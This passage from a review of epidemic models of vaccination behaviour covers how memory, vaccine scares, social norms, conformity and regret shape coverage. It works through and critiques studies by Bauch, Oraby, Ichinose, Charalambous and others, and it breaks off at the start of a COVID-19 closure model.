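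If p0 is below the critical coverage, vaccination cannot eliminate the disease, even if every newborn is vaccinated at the height of an epidemic, because parents who vaccinate in response to the disease stop as it disappears. Letting older children catch up does not change this. If parents respond only to current prevalence, the disease always settles at a steady level. If they respond to remembered prevalence, permanent cycles can appear, but only when the response is steep enough and the memory is neither very short nor very long.

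d'Onofrio and colleagues illustrate this with a measles-like disease that has an R0 of 10, a seven-day infection and a p0 of 75%. With a moderately steep response, cycles occur for mean memory lengths between about 200 and 660 days. When the response to low levels of disease is about three times as steep, the range extends from two months to more than six years. With a one-year memory in this second case, epidemics return about every 19 years. Coverage peaks at 92%, above the critical 90%, but averages less than 78%.

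When memory is very short, coverage stays close to the level parents would choose based on current prevalence. When memory is very long, it averages over whole epidemic cycles, so M barely changes and coverage is almost constant. When memory is of intermediate length, parents still vaccinate heavily after an epidemic has passed, and their alarm has faded by the time enough unvaccinated children have accumulated for another.

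The 19-year figure deserves some caution because prevalence in these simulations falls between epidemics to far less than one case in the world's population. A real disease would die out and return only if someone brought it in from elsewhere, which the equations exclude. d'Onofrio and colleagues note that similarly low values occur in standard models with seasonal transmission. The result that delayed reactions can sustain cycles seems more reliable than the predicted length of those cycles.

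### When a longer memory steadies uptake

A longer memory of disease keeps vaccination coverage up after an epidemic, because parents who remember an outbreak have a reason to vaccinate their children. A longer memory of side effects gives parents a reason to refuse, which keeps coverage down after a period of high uptake.

After years of high coverage, parents remember few outbreaks and many side effects, so memories of disease and of side effects both discourage vaccination; after years of low coverage, both encourage it. Side effects closely follow vaccination, but a fall in coverage leads to an epidemic only after enough susceptible children have been born. This extra lag allows even gradually fading memory to sustain cycles when parents remember disease, which it could not do if they remembered only side effects and prevalence were constant.

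A delay in learning about side effects can still be enough to cause persistent oscillations. Beauparlant (2016) reports this result for a model by Poletti, d'Onofrio and Manfredi in *Evolutionary Game Theory and the Spread of Influenza*.

Whether longer memory steadies or unsettles vaccination depends on how long the memory is compared with the swings. Longer memory steadied flu vaccination in the models of Cornforth and colleagues and of Wells and Bauch. The swings in the model of Cornforth and colleagues lasted only two years, so a memory of a few seasons could average them out. The measles-like cycles last a decade or two, and parents with a one-year memory remember only a small part of one. Lengthening their memory from one month to one year unsettles coverage, while lengthening it from one year to ten steadies it. Beauparlant likewise found that fading memory of flu prevalence caused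 oscillations when the memory was short. This averaging requires a memory spread over time, so a fixed delay does not produce it at any length.

### Two British vaccine scares

Remembered side effects cannot easily explain how a vaccine scare begins. If coverage has been steady for years, then so has the number of side effects, and the perceived risk in the illustrative model has no reason to jump. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, instead impose the change in perceived risk from outside:

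dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − ω(t))

The function ω(t) is the perceived vaccine risk relative to the risk of infection. It rises when the scare starts, may stay high for a while, and then returns to its old level as public health efforts restore confidence. Five shapes were tried for this curve, the simplest being a sudden jump followed by a straight-line decline.

A curve of this kind can also represent memory. If a scare is a single burst of bad news, the risk that people remember over time has the same shape as the delay distribution. The jump and decline would then correspond to a memory that fades linearly.

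Bauch and Bhattacharyya compared the model with vaccination coverage and reported cases during two vaccine scares in England and Wales. The first concerned the whole-cell whooping cough vaccine, with data from 1971 to 1988, and the second concerned the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with data from 1995 to 2009. Media reports of the alleged risks began in 1974 for the whooping cough vaccine and in 1998 for MMR. In both cases coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point, although the bad publicity had been immediate.

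In the model, copying produces this delay because refusal has to spread from parent to parent, and the response to disease produces smaller rises in coverage after outbreaks. Without copying, predicted coverage followed the general trend but reacted too sharply to small changes in prevalence. For both vaccines, the model with copying and a response to disease generally scored better than versions without one or both, on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The exception was a risk curve that rose gradually, levelled off and then declined, which did better on its own in three of four comparisons.

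That exception weakens the case that parents copied one another. Bauch and Bhattacharyya point out that a curve with enough free parameters can fit almost anything, and that nobody knows how perceived risk changed. But for the same reason, the coverage data cannot rule out that parents' fears simply built up slowly.

The fitted jump in perceived risk was 27-fold for whooping cough and about fourfold for MMR. For measles, the model also needed a delay of about 1.2 years between changes in disease and changes in coverage. Bauch and Bhattacharyya included this fixed delay because many parents postponed the MMR vaccine instead of refusing it. A lag in coverage therefore does not necessarily indicate memory.

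Forecasts are a harder test, because the model cannot be fitted to the data it is predicting. For whooping cough, Bauch and Bhattacharyya found that forecasts from data up to 1977 were poor. Adding 1978, the year of the first large epidemic of the scare, made them fairly accurate for both coverage and cases up to 1988, although it was not yet clear in 1978 that coverage had stopped falling. The model predicted one later outbreak a year early, and therefore also the rise in coverage that followed it. For MMR, forecasts became useful only with data up to 2005, when coverage was already recovering. They seem to have improved because the data included this recovery, since measles cases remained too few and too irregular for a simple SIR model to follow until 2008.

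## Childhood vaccination under social norms

The imitation model that Bauch and Bhattacharyya fitted to the British vaccine scares explains refusal better than acceptance. In the model, parents have almost no reason to vaccinate when a disease is rare, so very high coverage cannot last. Yet whooping cough coverage in Britain recovered from the scare and then stayed high for two decades, even though there were few cases. Oraby, Thampi and Bauch (2014) proposed in *The influence of social norms on the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour* that parents also vaccinate because other parents approve of it. Adding approval to the payoffs can make either full coverage or refusal stable.

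### What others do and what others approve of

*Perceived Social Norms and Vaccine Hesitancy* (Dempsey and Wood, 2025) gives examples of how researchers measure descriptive norms (what people think others do) and injunctive norms (what they think others approve of). For a descriptive norm, one survey asked people how many of the participants from Rome would accept a vaccine if invited that week. For an injunctive norm, another asked British parents to what extent they thought most other parents believed that vaccine safety data are often fabricated. Perceptions of the two norms can differ. For example, a parent may know that most families vaccinate but think that nobody would mind if hers did not.

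Other people's behaviour (the descriptive norm) is useful information for a parent who is unsure what to do, but their disapproval (the injunctive norm) penalises even a parent who has no doubts. Oraby and colleagues note that this penalty is usually guilt or the discomfort of standing out, since other parents may see refusal as irresponsible. They treat the copying in earlier imitation models as a descriptive norm and add the injunctive norm to the payoffs.

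### Group pressure in the payoffs

If x is the share of parents who vaccinate and I is prevalence, the payoffs are

vaccinating: −rV + δ₀x

not vaccinating: −cI + δ₀(1 − x)

where rV is the perceived risk of the vaccine, cI is the perceived risk of infection, and δ₀ is the strength of group pressure. Parents gain approval in proportion to the number of others who made the same choice. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives cI − rV + δ₀(2x − 1). Dividing by c and putting the result into the imitation equation gives

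dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − m + δ(2x − 1))

with m = rV/c and δ = δ₀/c. The division expresses vaccine cost and group pressure in units of prevalence. If m is 50 per 100,000, parents consider the vaccine exactly as risky as going without it when 50 people in 100,000 are infected.

Suppose nearly everybody vaccinates and the disease has gone. Then I is 0, x is close to 1, and the last bracket is close to δ − m. If δ exceeds m, group pressure outweighs the relative disadvantage of vaccinating, so the remaining refusers switch and full coverage is stable.

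With no infection present, the two actions are equally attractive when

x = ½(1 + m/δ)

If the cost is 50 and the group pressure δ is 100, both per 100,000, the cost is half of δ and the formula gives a tipping point of 75% coverage. At 80% coverage, the approval term is 100 × 0.6, or 60, which exceeds the cost by 10, so coverage rises. At 70%, the approval term is 40, which is less than the cost, so coverage falls. At exactly 75%, coverage stays constant until something disturbs it.

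The x in this formula is actual coverage, but norms influence people through the coverage they perceive. Dempsey and Wood report several studies in which people underestimated how many others intended to vaccinate. If parents in the example thought coverage was ten points lower than it was, the tipping point would rise to 85%.

### How refusal becomes stable

Falling coverage eventually brings the disease back, which gives parents a reason to vaccinate again. *Modeling Parental Acceptance of Vaccination for Paediatric Infectious Diseases* (Oraby, 2014) models whooping cough with an R0 of 18, a 22-day infection and a birth rate of one per 50 people a year. With these values, prevalence settles at about 114 per 100,000 if nobody vaccinates.

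In the worked example, that is not enough to restart vaccination. The first parent to vaccinate would face a vaccine cost of 50 and lose approval worth 100, a total of 150 against an infection risk of 114. In general, refusal is stable when m + δ exceeds the prevalence that the disease reaches without vaccination. Social pressure then keeps everyone refusing, just as it keeps the last few parents vaccinating when everyone else does.

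The next table applies the model's formulas to a vaccine cost of 50 per 100,000:

| Group pressure δ (per 100,000) | Where coverage can settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53%, with the disease still present |
| 30 | 56%, with the disease still present |
| 55 | 84% with the disease still present, or 100% without it |
| 60 | 100%, without the disease |
| 100 | 100% without the disease, or 0% with it |

More pressure is therefore not always safer. At a pressure of 60, full coverage is the only stable outcome, but at 100 it is also possible that nobody vaccinates. Coverage can also swing around a partial level instead of settling there. When Oraby and colleagues simulated a pressure of 55, the swings around 84% barely died down.

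Weak social pressure mostly strengthens the existing majority. At a vaccine cost of 50, coverage is 53% without a norm, and a pressure of 30 raises it slightly. At a cost of 70, the same pressure lowers coverage from 36% to 23%.

When two outcomes are stable, a temporary shock can have permanent effects. Oraby and colleagues simulated vaccine scares in the population with a pressure of 100, starting from 80% coverage. Perceived vaccine risk jumped and then returned to normal over three years. After a fivefold jump, coverage dipped and recovered to 100%. After a tenfold jump, coverage fell so far that pressure from non-vaccinators became dominant, and it kept falling to zero even after perceived risk had returned to normal.

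The outcome also depends on how fast parents copy each other. From a starting coverage of 60% and without any scare, the population reached full coverage when copying was slow and zero coverage when it was 50% faster. This is probably because 60% is below the disease-free tipping point, so coverage starts to fall, and slow copying leaves time for an outbreak to reverse the fall.

No country is known to have settled at zero coverage. Oraby and colleagues suggest that the model may instead describe small, close-knit communities, such as certain religious groups that refuse vaccines despite repeated outbreaks. *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use* also describes refusal as clustered in certain places and socioeconomic or religious groups, and as a social norm itself. Clustering fits the model, but it would also arise if people who already distrusted vaccines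 tended to live near each other.

Stable refusal also depends on the assumption that refusers exert as much pressure as vaccinators. Oraby and colleagues call this a useful simplification that may not be justified, and they found little research on how refusers enforce their views. If refusers exerted no pressure in the worked example, the disease-free tipping point would fall from 75% to 50%. Zero coverage would no longer be stable, because the infection risk of 114 would only have to exceed the vaccine cost of 50.

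### Whooping cough in the UK, with and without norms

Oraby and colleagues fitted the model to yearly UK data on whooping cough vaccine coverage and incidence. As in the earlier study of the scare, perceived vaccine risk jumped in 1974 and then fell linearly to its old level.

Without the norm term, the model fitted the scare years (1971 to 1988) fairly well, as in the earlier study, but fitted the whole period from 1967 to 2010 much worse. It predicted too little vaccination after 1990 and, as a result, a large epidemic between 2000 and 2010 that never happened. Its fit to cases during the scare also got worse.

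With the norm term, the model better fitted the scare years and the high coverage after 1990, and it reproduced the very low incidence after 2000. Oraby and colleagues compared the two versions using the corrected Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. The score was −144.14 without norms and −160.32 with them. For 44 yearly data points, that difference means the norm term reduced the squared error by roughly a third.

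With the estimated values of δ and m, full coverage is the only stable outcome for the UK, as in the table's row for a pressure of 60. The fit therefore supports the claim that a norm can sustain vaccination, but it gives no evidence that the UK was ever at risk of settling into refusal. The scare still had a long effect in the fitted model. When Oraby and colleagues removed it, coverage kept climbing through the 1970s and 1980s. In the version with the scare, coverage was still lower in 2010, some 30 years after perceived risk had returned to normal.

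### Whether the better fit shows that norms were the cause

A gap of 16 points is large by the usual standards for this score, so the extra parameter captures more than noise. However, the calculation treats each year's error as independent. A model that predicts too little vaccination in one year will usually do so in the next, so 44 years of data contain less information than 44 independent observations, and the score overstates the evidence.

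A more serious problem is that the model is compared with a version without norms, which gives parents no reason to vaccinate when the disease is absent. Almost any added reason would improve that version. At coverage between 90% and 100%, the factor 2x − 1 varies only from 0.8 to 1, so the norm term works much like a fixed bonus for vaccinating. Advice from doctors or easier access to the vaccine could have provided a similar bonus.

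d'Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012), in *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices*, offer an explanation of this kind for measles vaccination in Italy, where voluntary uptake rose considerably after public campaigns. In their model, parents learn from health authorities as well as from each other. Wang and colleagues explain that a strong enough public effort makes elimination possible in this model without any group pressure, and that it accounts for the Italian increase much better than imitation alone. Oraby and colleagues did not test such a model on the UK data.

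Data from periods of low coverage would better distinguish the two explanations. Coverage in England and Wales had fallen to 30% by 1978. At that level the norm term is −0.4δ, so it discourages vaccination, whereas public information would still encourage it. A norm should therefore slow the early part of a recovery and speed up the later part. Comparing the explanations over those years, or measuring approval directly in a survey, would be more informative than the overall score.

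The UK also replaced the whole-cell whooping cough vaccine with an acellular one between 1967 and 2010. Oraby and colleagues argue that this should not matter because the scare was over by then. But parents may have trusted the new vaccine more, and the model keeps the perceived vaccine risk constant after the scare. The model also treats the vaccine as giving perfect, permanent protection, whereas *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales*, a later modelling study, allows for partial protection that wears off. Changing that assumption would alter how much disease follows from a given coverage, and so how much is left for the norm term to explain.

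Even if social influence was the cause, the data cannot show that it took the form of approval. Because x stands in for both kinds of norm, the same term could represent parents who find it reassuring to do what most others do. Survey results give some support to that interpretation. Dempsey and Wood conclude that injunctive norms are less strongly associated with vaccination than descriptive norms. In one study of students and COVID-19 vaccines, the link between injunctive norms and hesitancy disappeared once the analysis included descriptive norms. Most of this research measured norms and hesitancy at the same time, so it cannot establish whether perceived norms change people's decisions or people's decisions affect how they perceive the norms.

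The effect of the social-norm term also depends on the rest of the model. *Modeling the Effect of Observational Social Learning on Parental Decision-Making* (Oraby and Balogh, 2022) uses the same term, δ(2x − 1), in a network of households where parents follow logit choice. Here x is the share of a household's contacts who vaccinate. Varying δ from 0.025 to 0.225 made almost no noticeable difference to vaccination or to the size of epidemics. Pressure on that scale is weak, since even at 0.225, unanimous support among contacts raises an undecided parent's chance of vaccinating from 50% to only 56%. In a well-mixed population of such parents, δ would have to exceed 2 before group pressure alone could create two stable outcomes.

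### Parents who misjudge losses and small probabilities

In the 2014 model, parents may overestimate the vaccine's risk, but they weigh the perceived risk consistently. Oraby and Bauch (2015), in *Bounded rationality alters the dynamics of paediatric immunization acceptance*, replaced this assumption with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here a healthy child. They give losses more weight than equal gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight.

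The third feature matters most when the disease is rare. Oraby and Bauch put the chance of acute encephalopathy (a serious brain disorder) after the vaccine at no more than about 1 in 100,000. Under a standard weighting formula from prospect theory with fairly strong distortion, parents would treat that probability as if it were about 1 in 300. When there is no disease, there is no infection risk to offset this fear, so approval has to outweigh a much larger perceived risk from the vaccine.

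Oraby and Bauch also let vaccinators and refusers exert different amounts of pressure, and let the vaccine be imperfect. Without the psychological distortions, full vaccination was still stable if pressure from vaccinators exceeded the total perceived cost of the vaccine, but it no longer guaranteed elimination. With an R0 of 17, the vaccine had to be more than 94.1% effective to eliminate the disease even if every child received it. Oraby and Bauch cite an effectiveness of 80% to 90% for the acellular whooping cough vaccine, so even a norm that led every parent to vaccinate would reduce the disease without eliminating it.

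Adding the distortions generally made elimination harder. With one set of parameter values, a more effective vaccine made coverage swing endlessly, where the undistorted version predicted elimination. With another set and strong pressure from vaccinators, the disease could disappear if initial coverage was 99%, but coverage that started at 50% did not rise to a high level. But if parents ignored rare events altogether, they also ignored rare side effects and accepted the vaccine, provided enough others were already vaccinating.

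These results illustrate possible outcomes more than they predict likely ones. The model has eight parameters for parents' psychology, which Oraby and Bauch acknowledge are hard to estimate from existing vaccination data. They chose several sets of values to show different kinds of behaviour.

### Two stable outcomes without a norm

Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs*, found two stable levels of vaccination in a model with no reward for conformity. People decide before each epidemic season whether to take a vaccine that reduces their risk of infection at each exposure. After the season, each person compares results with someone else and may copy that person's choice.

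The second stable level comes from the vaccine's limited effectiveness. With an R0 of 2.5 and a vaccine that is 40% effective at each exposure, a vaccinated person in an unvaccinated population is exposed so often that the vaccine frequently fails. Vaccination lowers their risk of infection over the season by 15 percentage points, from 89% to 74%. If everybody else is vaccinated, exposure is less common and vaccination lowers the risk by 18 points. Over this range, other people's vaccination increases the benefit of one's own, which is the opposite of the incentive to free-ride.

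This produces hysteresis, meaning that vaccination coverage depends on its history as well as on current conditions. As the cost of the vaccine rises, coverage stays high up to a threshold and then collapses. Lowering the cost to just below that threshold does not restore coverage, because people start vaccinating again only at a still lower cost.

Fu and colleagues then added people with an aversion to vaccines, who perceive an extra cost of 0.1 on a scale where an infection costs 1. They placed 2,500 people on a grid, where each person could catch the disease from, and copy, only their four neighbours. When 50 people, or 2%, had a fixed aversion, the cost at which vaccination collapsed fell by more than half. The grid helps explain the effect, because 50 scattered refusers can have up to 200 neighbours, and those who copy them can pass refusal on.

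Aversion to vaccination did far less damage when people could copy beliefs as well as choices, even though half the population began averse. Vaccination was only slightly more fragile than it was without such beliefs, and the averse share settled at no more than about 6%. Whether averse people could change their minds therefore mattered more than how many there were at the start.

Whooping cough vaccine coverage in England and Wales took from 1978 to 1992 to climb from 30% to 91%, and Fu and colleagues suggest hysteresis as a reason. They did not fit their model to those figures, and its assumption that people decide each season whether to vaccinate is a poor match for a childhood programme. Bauch and Bhattacharyya had already reproduced much of the recovery with copying and a gradual decline in fear, and Oraby and colleagues had done so with a social norm whose estimated strength left only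 one stable outcome. The slow recovery is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms.

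## Seasonal vaccination with both memory and conformity

People deciding each autumn whether to get a flu vaccine can consider both their experience of past seasons and what their neighbours do. The flu model of Vardavas and colleagues includes discounted memory but no social influence. The norm model of Oraby and colleagues includes social pressure, but its parents respond only to current prevalence. Several later models of seasonal vaccination combine memory and social influence.

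When deciding whether to vaccinate, a person can copy the neighbour who did best or do what most neighbours did. In simulations, letting people learn from experience which of these habits to follow raises vaccination and makes epidemics smaller, but only if the share of people who follow the majority at the start is limited and people remember past outbreaks for long enough.

### Following the majority

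Ichinose and Kurisaku (2016), in *Positive and negative effects of social impact on evolutionary vaccination game in networks*, gave people both habits in fixed proportions. Before each flu season, a person follows the majority of their neighbours with probability α, and otherwise compares payoffs with one neighbour picked at random. Vaccination costs C and protects completely, an infection costs 1, and staying well without a vaccine costs nothing. A person who compares payoffs copies the neighbour with probability

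1/(1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/κ))

where κ is the amount of noise, set to 0.1. At C = 0.3, a vaccinated person who looks at an unvaccinated neighbour who stayed well will give up the vaccine with a probability of 95%. If the neighbour caught flu, the probability is 0.1%. The majority rule has even less noise in it. People have four neighbours on average, and they practically always follow a majority of three to one.

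The simulations covered 1,600 people over 1,000 seasons on three kinds of network, with half of the people vaccinated at the start. In a square lattice, people's neighbours are those next to them. In a random regular network, everybody has four neighbours from anywhere in the population. In a scale-free network, most people have few contacts, but a few hubs have very many. Ichinose and Kurisaku adjusted the transmission rate so that flu would infect 90% of people in each network if nobody got vaccinated.

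Conformity lowered coverage in the lattice and the random regular network. In the scale-free network, it raised coverage when the vaccine cost less than about 0.4 and lowered it when the cost was above 0.5. Ichinose and Kurisaku attribute both results to how many people would have vaccinated without conformity. In the scale-free network, more than half would have taken a cheap vaccine, so following the majority led more people to vaccinate. In the other two networks, vaccinators would mostly have been a minority.

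To see how strong this amplification can be, suppose that everybody followed the majority of their four neighbours and tossed a coin when the neighbours were evenly split. If vaccinated people were scattered at random, coverage of 70% would rise to 78% in one season, and coverage of 30% would fall to 22%. Oraby and colleagues' norm term strengthens majorities in the same way.

The effect of the network is less certain. Ichinose and Kurisaku mention an earlier model of peer pressure in which conformity could help or harm in every kind of network. They suggest that the results differ because the earlier model used social pressure to adjust the comparison of payoffs, while theirs keeps the two rules separate. Chang and colleagues describe a model in which imitation encouraged vaccination on both random and scale-free networks when its cost was low, and self-centred people were more likely to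 vaccinate when the cost was high.

Strong conformity also preserves a population's initial coverage. In the scale-free network, initial coverage had little effect at α = 0.1, because people mostly responded to payoffs. At α = 0.9, a population that began with high coverage kept vaccinating even when the vaccine was expensive, and one that began with low coverage tended to stay low. This is probably why flexible imitators do well only if conformists are not too common at first, since people who follow the majority respond to an epidemic only after enough of their neighbours have.

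Conformity has its full effect only when individuals also give some weight to payoffs. Ichinose and Kurisaku found that the benefit and harm of conformity were both larger at α = 0.9 than at 0.95. At α = 1, the cost of the vaccine had no effect, and coverage drifted at random, averaging about 50% across simulations.

### Why memory helps only when the vaccine is cheap

Chang and colleagues report that longer memory raises coverage when vaccination is cheap and lowers it when vaccination is expensive. The finding seems to come from *Rational behavior is a ‘double-edged sword’ when considering voluntary vaccination* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2012). In that paper's model, people add up their present and past payoffs, giving older ones less weight, and are more likely to copy neighbours with a higher total.

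The copying rule of Ichinose and Kurisaku can illustrate how cost might reverse the effect. Suppose an unvaccinated person has a 50% chance of catching flu each season, and a vaccinated neighbour compares their average payoffs over the seasons they remember. The table gives the chance that the vaccinated person then gives up the vaccine:

| Seasons remembered | Vaccine costs 0.3 | Vaccine costs 0.7 |
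|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% |
| 8 | 21% | 79% |

When people remember only one season, the cost of the vaccine hardly matters, because an unvaccinated neighbour either caught flu, which is worse than paying for the vaccine, or did not, which is better. Over eight seasons luck evens out and the neighbour's average loss is usually close to 0.5, so vaccinating is clearly better at a cost of 0.3 and worse at 0.7. Longer memory therefore makes people better judges of their own interest, which is to go without the vaccine when it is expensive.

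The calculation keeps the infection risk fixed, whereas in an epidemic the risk falls as more people vaccinate. The falling risk limits how far coverage can rise but does not remove the difference between cheap and expensive vaccines. That difference also explains the "double-edged sword" in the title of the study by Zhang and colleagues, since decisions that are more rational for each person can leave the population with more flu.

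In the second model by Zhang and colleagues, people compare the share of the population infected last season with a personal threshold. They become more likely to vaccinate if the share was above their threshold and less likely if it was below. According to Chang and colleagues, when the vaccine was cheap, epidemics were larger with this rule than without it. People with high thresholds tended not to vaccinate, however little the vaccine cost.

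Han and Sun (2014), in *Can memory and conformism resolve the vaccination dilemma?*, found that people in their model are more inclined to vaccinate if they remember only their own payoffs from the last season. Long memory has benefits elsewhere, and a difference in vaccine cost could explain the conflict, since in the table a short memory keeps more people vaccinating at a cost of 0.7. But Han and Sun also gave well-connected people a large influence on others, which could change the effect of memory. They found fewer infections when people relied mostly on their own payoffs and did not trust these celebrities too much.

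### Payoffs and three kinds of norm

Charalambous (2026), in *Regret, uncertainty, and bounded rationality in norm-driven decisions*, replaced the choice between two habits with a weighted sum. Each person has a personal norm p, which is their own view of how right it is to vaccinate, a descriptive expectation d of how many others vaccinate, and an injunctive expectation j of how far others approve. All three lie between 0 and 1. The advantage of vaccinating works out as

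ΔU = wM(πV − πN) + wP(2p − 1) + wD(2d − 1) + wI(2j − 1)

where πV and πN are the remembered payoffs of vaccinating and not vaccinating, and the four weights add up to 1. Each norm term has the same form as the group pressure of Oraby and colleagues. People then follow logit choice with a sensitivity λ of 1/k, so a larger k means noisier decisions.

The payoff of vaccinating is constant, so memory affects only the payoff of not vaccinating, πN. This is a weighted average, over the last m seasons, of 1 minus the expected cost of infection. Each season has S times the weight of the one after it, where S is a person's perceived chance of having stayed safe last season. At S = 0.9, the season three years before the latest one has 73% of the latest season's weight. At S = 0.5 it has 13%, so frightened people give little weight to seasons several years back, even when m is large.

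The weights also change from season to season, depending on how afraid people are, how uncertain they are about their risk, and whether their neighbours behave consistently and agree with each other. For a person who had a 40% chance of catching flu last season and knows the health of all their neighbours, three quarters of whom vaccinate steadily, the formulas with standard settings give 12% of the weight to payoffs, 50% to the personal norm, 8% to the descriptive expectation and 30% to the injunctive one.

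Charalambous simulated 500 people who had six contacts each on average and observed each other through a second, partly overlapping network. Each season included 1,000 simulated epidemics, which supplied the infection risks that people responded to.

The paper gives the cost of vaccination as 1 and the cost of infection as 0.1, but these values are probably swapped. With these costs and k = 0.1, someone who considered only payoffs would vaccinate less than once in 8,000 seasons, yet the simulations without norms produced substantial vaccination. The 2024 version of the model sets the vaccination cost at 0.1. If 0.1 is also the intended value here, the vaccination cost is low, and these simulations could not have revealed any harm that longer memory does when the cost is high.

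### Why norms partly replace memory

When people based their decisions on payoffs alone, infections fell as memory lengthened from one season to two and then to four. Vaccination coverage also rose, but it soon levelled off. Both coverage and infections varied a lot from season to season with one season of memory, and much less with four. Extending memory to eight seasons made little further difference.

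When people remembered four seasons, adding norms cut infections further but barely changed average vaccination coverage. Norms also made the length of memory matter much less. Even when people remembered only one season, their behaviour was steady and outbreaks were fairly small. Charalambous concludes that norms partly substitute for individual experience.

The weights partly explain this. If remembering more seasons moves the payoff difference πV − πN from 0 to 0.1, with k = 0.1, the chance of vaccinating rises from 50% to 73% when only payoffs count. It rises to only 53% when payoffs have 12% of the weight and the norms are neutral. Memory will matter less in any model that shifts weight from remembered payoffs to something steadier.

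The norms are steady because they carry over from past seasons. Each season, personal norms move 1% of the way towards a mix of the person's own intention and their neighbours' behaviour. Injunctive expectations move 10% of the way, and descriptive expectations catch up at once. By itself, a personal norm would take 69 seasons to lose half of its original value, and an injunctive expectation would take between six and seven. So a person with m = 1 has forgotten last year's infection risk by next year, but still holds an opinion shaped by decades of vaccination seasons.

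This slowness makes the model less realistic. People start with random norms, and even after 200 seasons, the length of the longest simulations, a personal norm still contains 13% of its starting value. No real population faces the same flu and the same vaccine for that long.

The distribution of vaccination matters as well as its average level. Suppose coverage is 80% and everybody has six contacts. If the unvaccinated are scattered at random, each has 1.2 unvaccinated contacts on average. If they are clustered so that half of their contacts are also unvaccinated, each has 3, and flu spreads among them much more easily. Charalambous found that longer memory broke up these clusters when people based their decisions on payoffs alone. When norms also influenced decisions, the clusters were already smaller and memory hardly affected them.

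Social influence scatters refusers in the model, which is surprising because following the majority of one's neighbours would normally bring similar people together. This may not happen here because people observe others through a network that only partly matches their physical contacts, and because their personal norms start out random and change slowly, which keeps neighbours from becoming alike. A stronger pull towards the local majority could make refusers cluster instead.

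The weights differ in a preprint of the same study, *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (Charalambous, 2025). Its formulas give payoffs a weight of 50% in the earlier example, not 12%, so the same change in remembered payoffs would raise the chance of vaccinating to 62%. Both versions describe the same effect of memory. Either the substitution holds under both sets of weights, which would make it more convincing, or one set contains a mistake.

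### Regret, noise and the number of parameters

Remembered payoffs can also affect the choice through regret. In the 2026 model, the worse option loses an extra η1 times the payoff difference raised to the power η2. When η2 = 1, this multiplies the difference by 1 + η1. If η1 is also 1, the difference doubles, so people who use payoffs alone behave exactly as they would without regret but with half the noise.

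That equivalence explains why the effect of regret depended on how noisy people's decisions were. Without norms, stronger regret increased infections when decisions were already precise (k = 0.1), but moderate regret reduced them when decisions were noisier (k = 0.5). Infections were lowest at an intermediate level of noise, and more regret moves precise people further from that level and noisy people closer to it. According to the preprint, people who follow payoffs very closely swing between free-riding and full compliance, which causes repeated outbreaks. Norms dampen these swings, so in the published simulations with norms, the most precise decisions gave the fewest infections.

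Charalambous lists 18 parameters. Five cover the population size, the disease and how the simulation runs, and two describe outside campaigns. The other eleven concern behaviour: two for costs, one for the length of memory, two for regret, one for noise, two for uncertainty and three for how fast norms change. The model also requires choices about the networks and the formulas for the weights. Studies of regret and of choice under uncertainty guided some of the parameter values, but Charalambous did not fit any of them to an epidemic.

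Ichinose and Kurisaku's model has only three behavioural parameters: the cost of the vaccine, the strength of conformity and the noise. Its results also rest on simulation alone, but it is much easier to see which assumption produces which result. In the eleven-parameter model, many other combinations of values might give the same steady vaccination. The claim that norms replace memory would be easier to test than that whole model. If the claim is right, a bout of flu should change next year's decision less among people who have strong views about vaccination, or whose friends do, than among others.

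### What the 2024 model found differently

In *Social norm dynamics in a behavioral epidemic model*, Charalambous (2024) tested the earlier model on 100 people. This model has the same remembered payoffs and three norms, but no regret. Without an outside campaign, it has five behavioural parameters: the two costs, the length of memory, the maximum level of panic and how much attention people give to infections in the whole community. Frightened people rely more on payoffs and on what others do, and less on what they and others think is right. Panic also makes them worse at telling which payoff is higher.

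Longer memory again raised coverage and reduced infections, with diminishing gains. At a memory of four seasons, norms raised coverage well above the level that people reached through payoffs alone. Norms therefore reduced infections by increasing vaccination, whereas in the 2026 model they did so mostly by making vaccination steadier and better distributed.

Panic may explain the difference. Without norms, coverage in the 2024 model stalled at about 50% for highly infectious diseases because frightened people chose almost at random. Norms settled at about 70% in a typical case, so they could raise coverage. In the main 2026 simulations, people's choices were much less random and payoffs alone led many of them to vaccinate, so norms had less room to raise average coverage.

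Norms also kept about 20% of people vaccinating in the 2024 model when the disease barely spread, whereas payoffs alone would have brought coverage close to zero. Charalambous attributes the remaining coverage to the random starting values, which averaged 50% and persisted under the norm dynamics. If nearly everybody had initially disapproved of vaccination, the same persistence might instead have kept coverage low when the disease became dangerous.

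To see which norm mattered most, Charalambous fixed each one in turn at its random starting values. Fixing injunctive expectations increased infections the most and drew coverage towards 50%, while fixing descriptive expectations increased infections the least. There were more infections with either personal norms or injunctive expectations fixed than with no norms at all.

Part of this ranking follows from the model's structure. Injunctive expectations affect descriptive ones directly, but descriptive expectations do not affect either of the other norms and lose influence when neighbours keep changing their minds, as tends to happen in a large outbreak. The surveys that Dempsey and Wood reviewed point to the reverse ranking.

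The two models also give different results for campaigns that pull norms towards a lower level than they would reach unaided. In the 2024 model, such a campaign increased infections when it acted on personal norms or injunctive expectations, as one would expect if it persuaded people that vaccinating mattered less. In the 2026 paper, Charalambous describes a similar campaign as reducing infections, most of all when it acted on personal norms. A lower target could help if it spread vaccination more evenly, but the 2026 paper does not show that it did, and the 2024 result is easier to explain.

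## Public support for closures when losses accumulate

In the first months of COVID-19, protection depended largely on school and workplace closures. Unlike flu vaccination, which is a personal choice, closures applied to everybody and needed continuing public support. Pedro, Ndjomatchoua and colleagues (2020), in *Conditions for a Second Wave of COVID-19*, modelled a government that closes and reopens schools and workplaces according to majority opinion. Opinion spreads by imitation dynamics, and people turn against closures as social and economic losses mount.

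### Infection, opinion and losses

The disease component is an SIR model with an additional group E, for people who are infected but not yet infectious:

dS/dt = −β(1 − C)SI, dE/dt = β(1 − C)SI − σE, dI/dt = σE − γI

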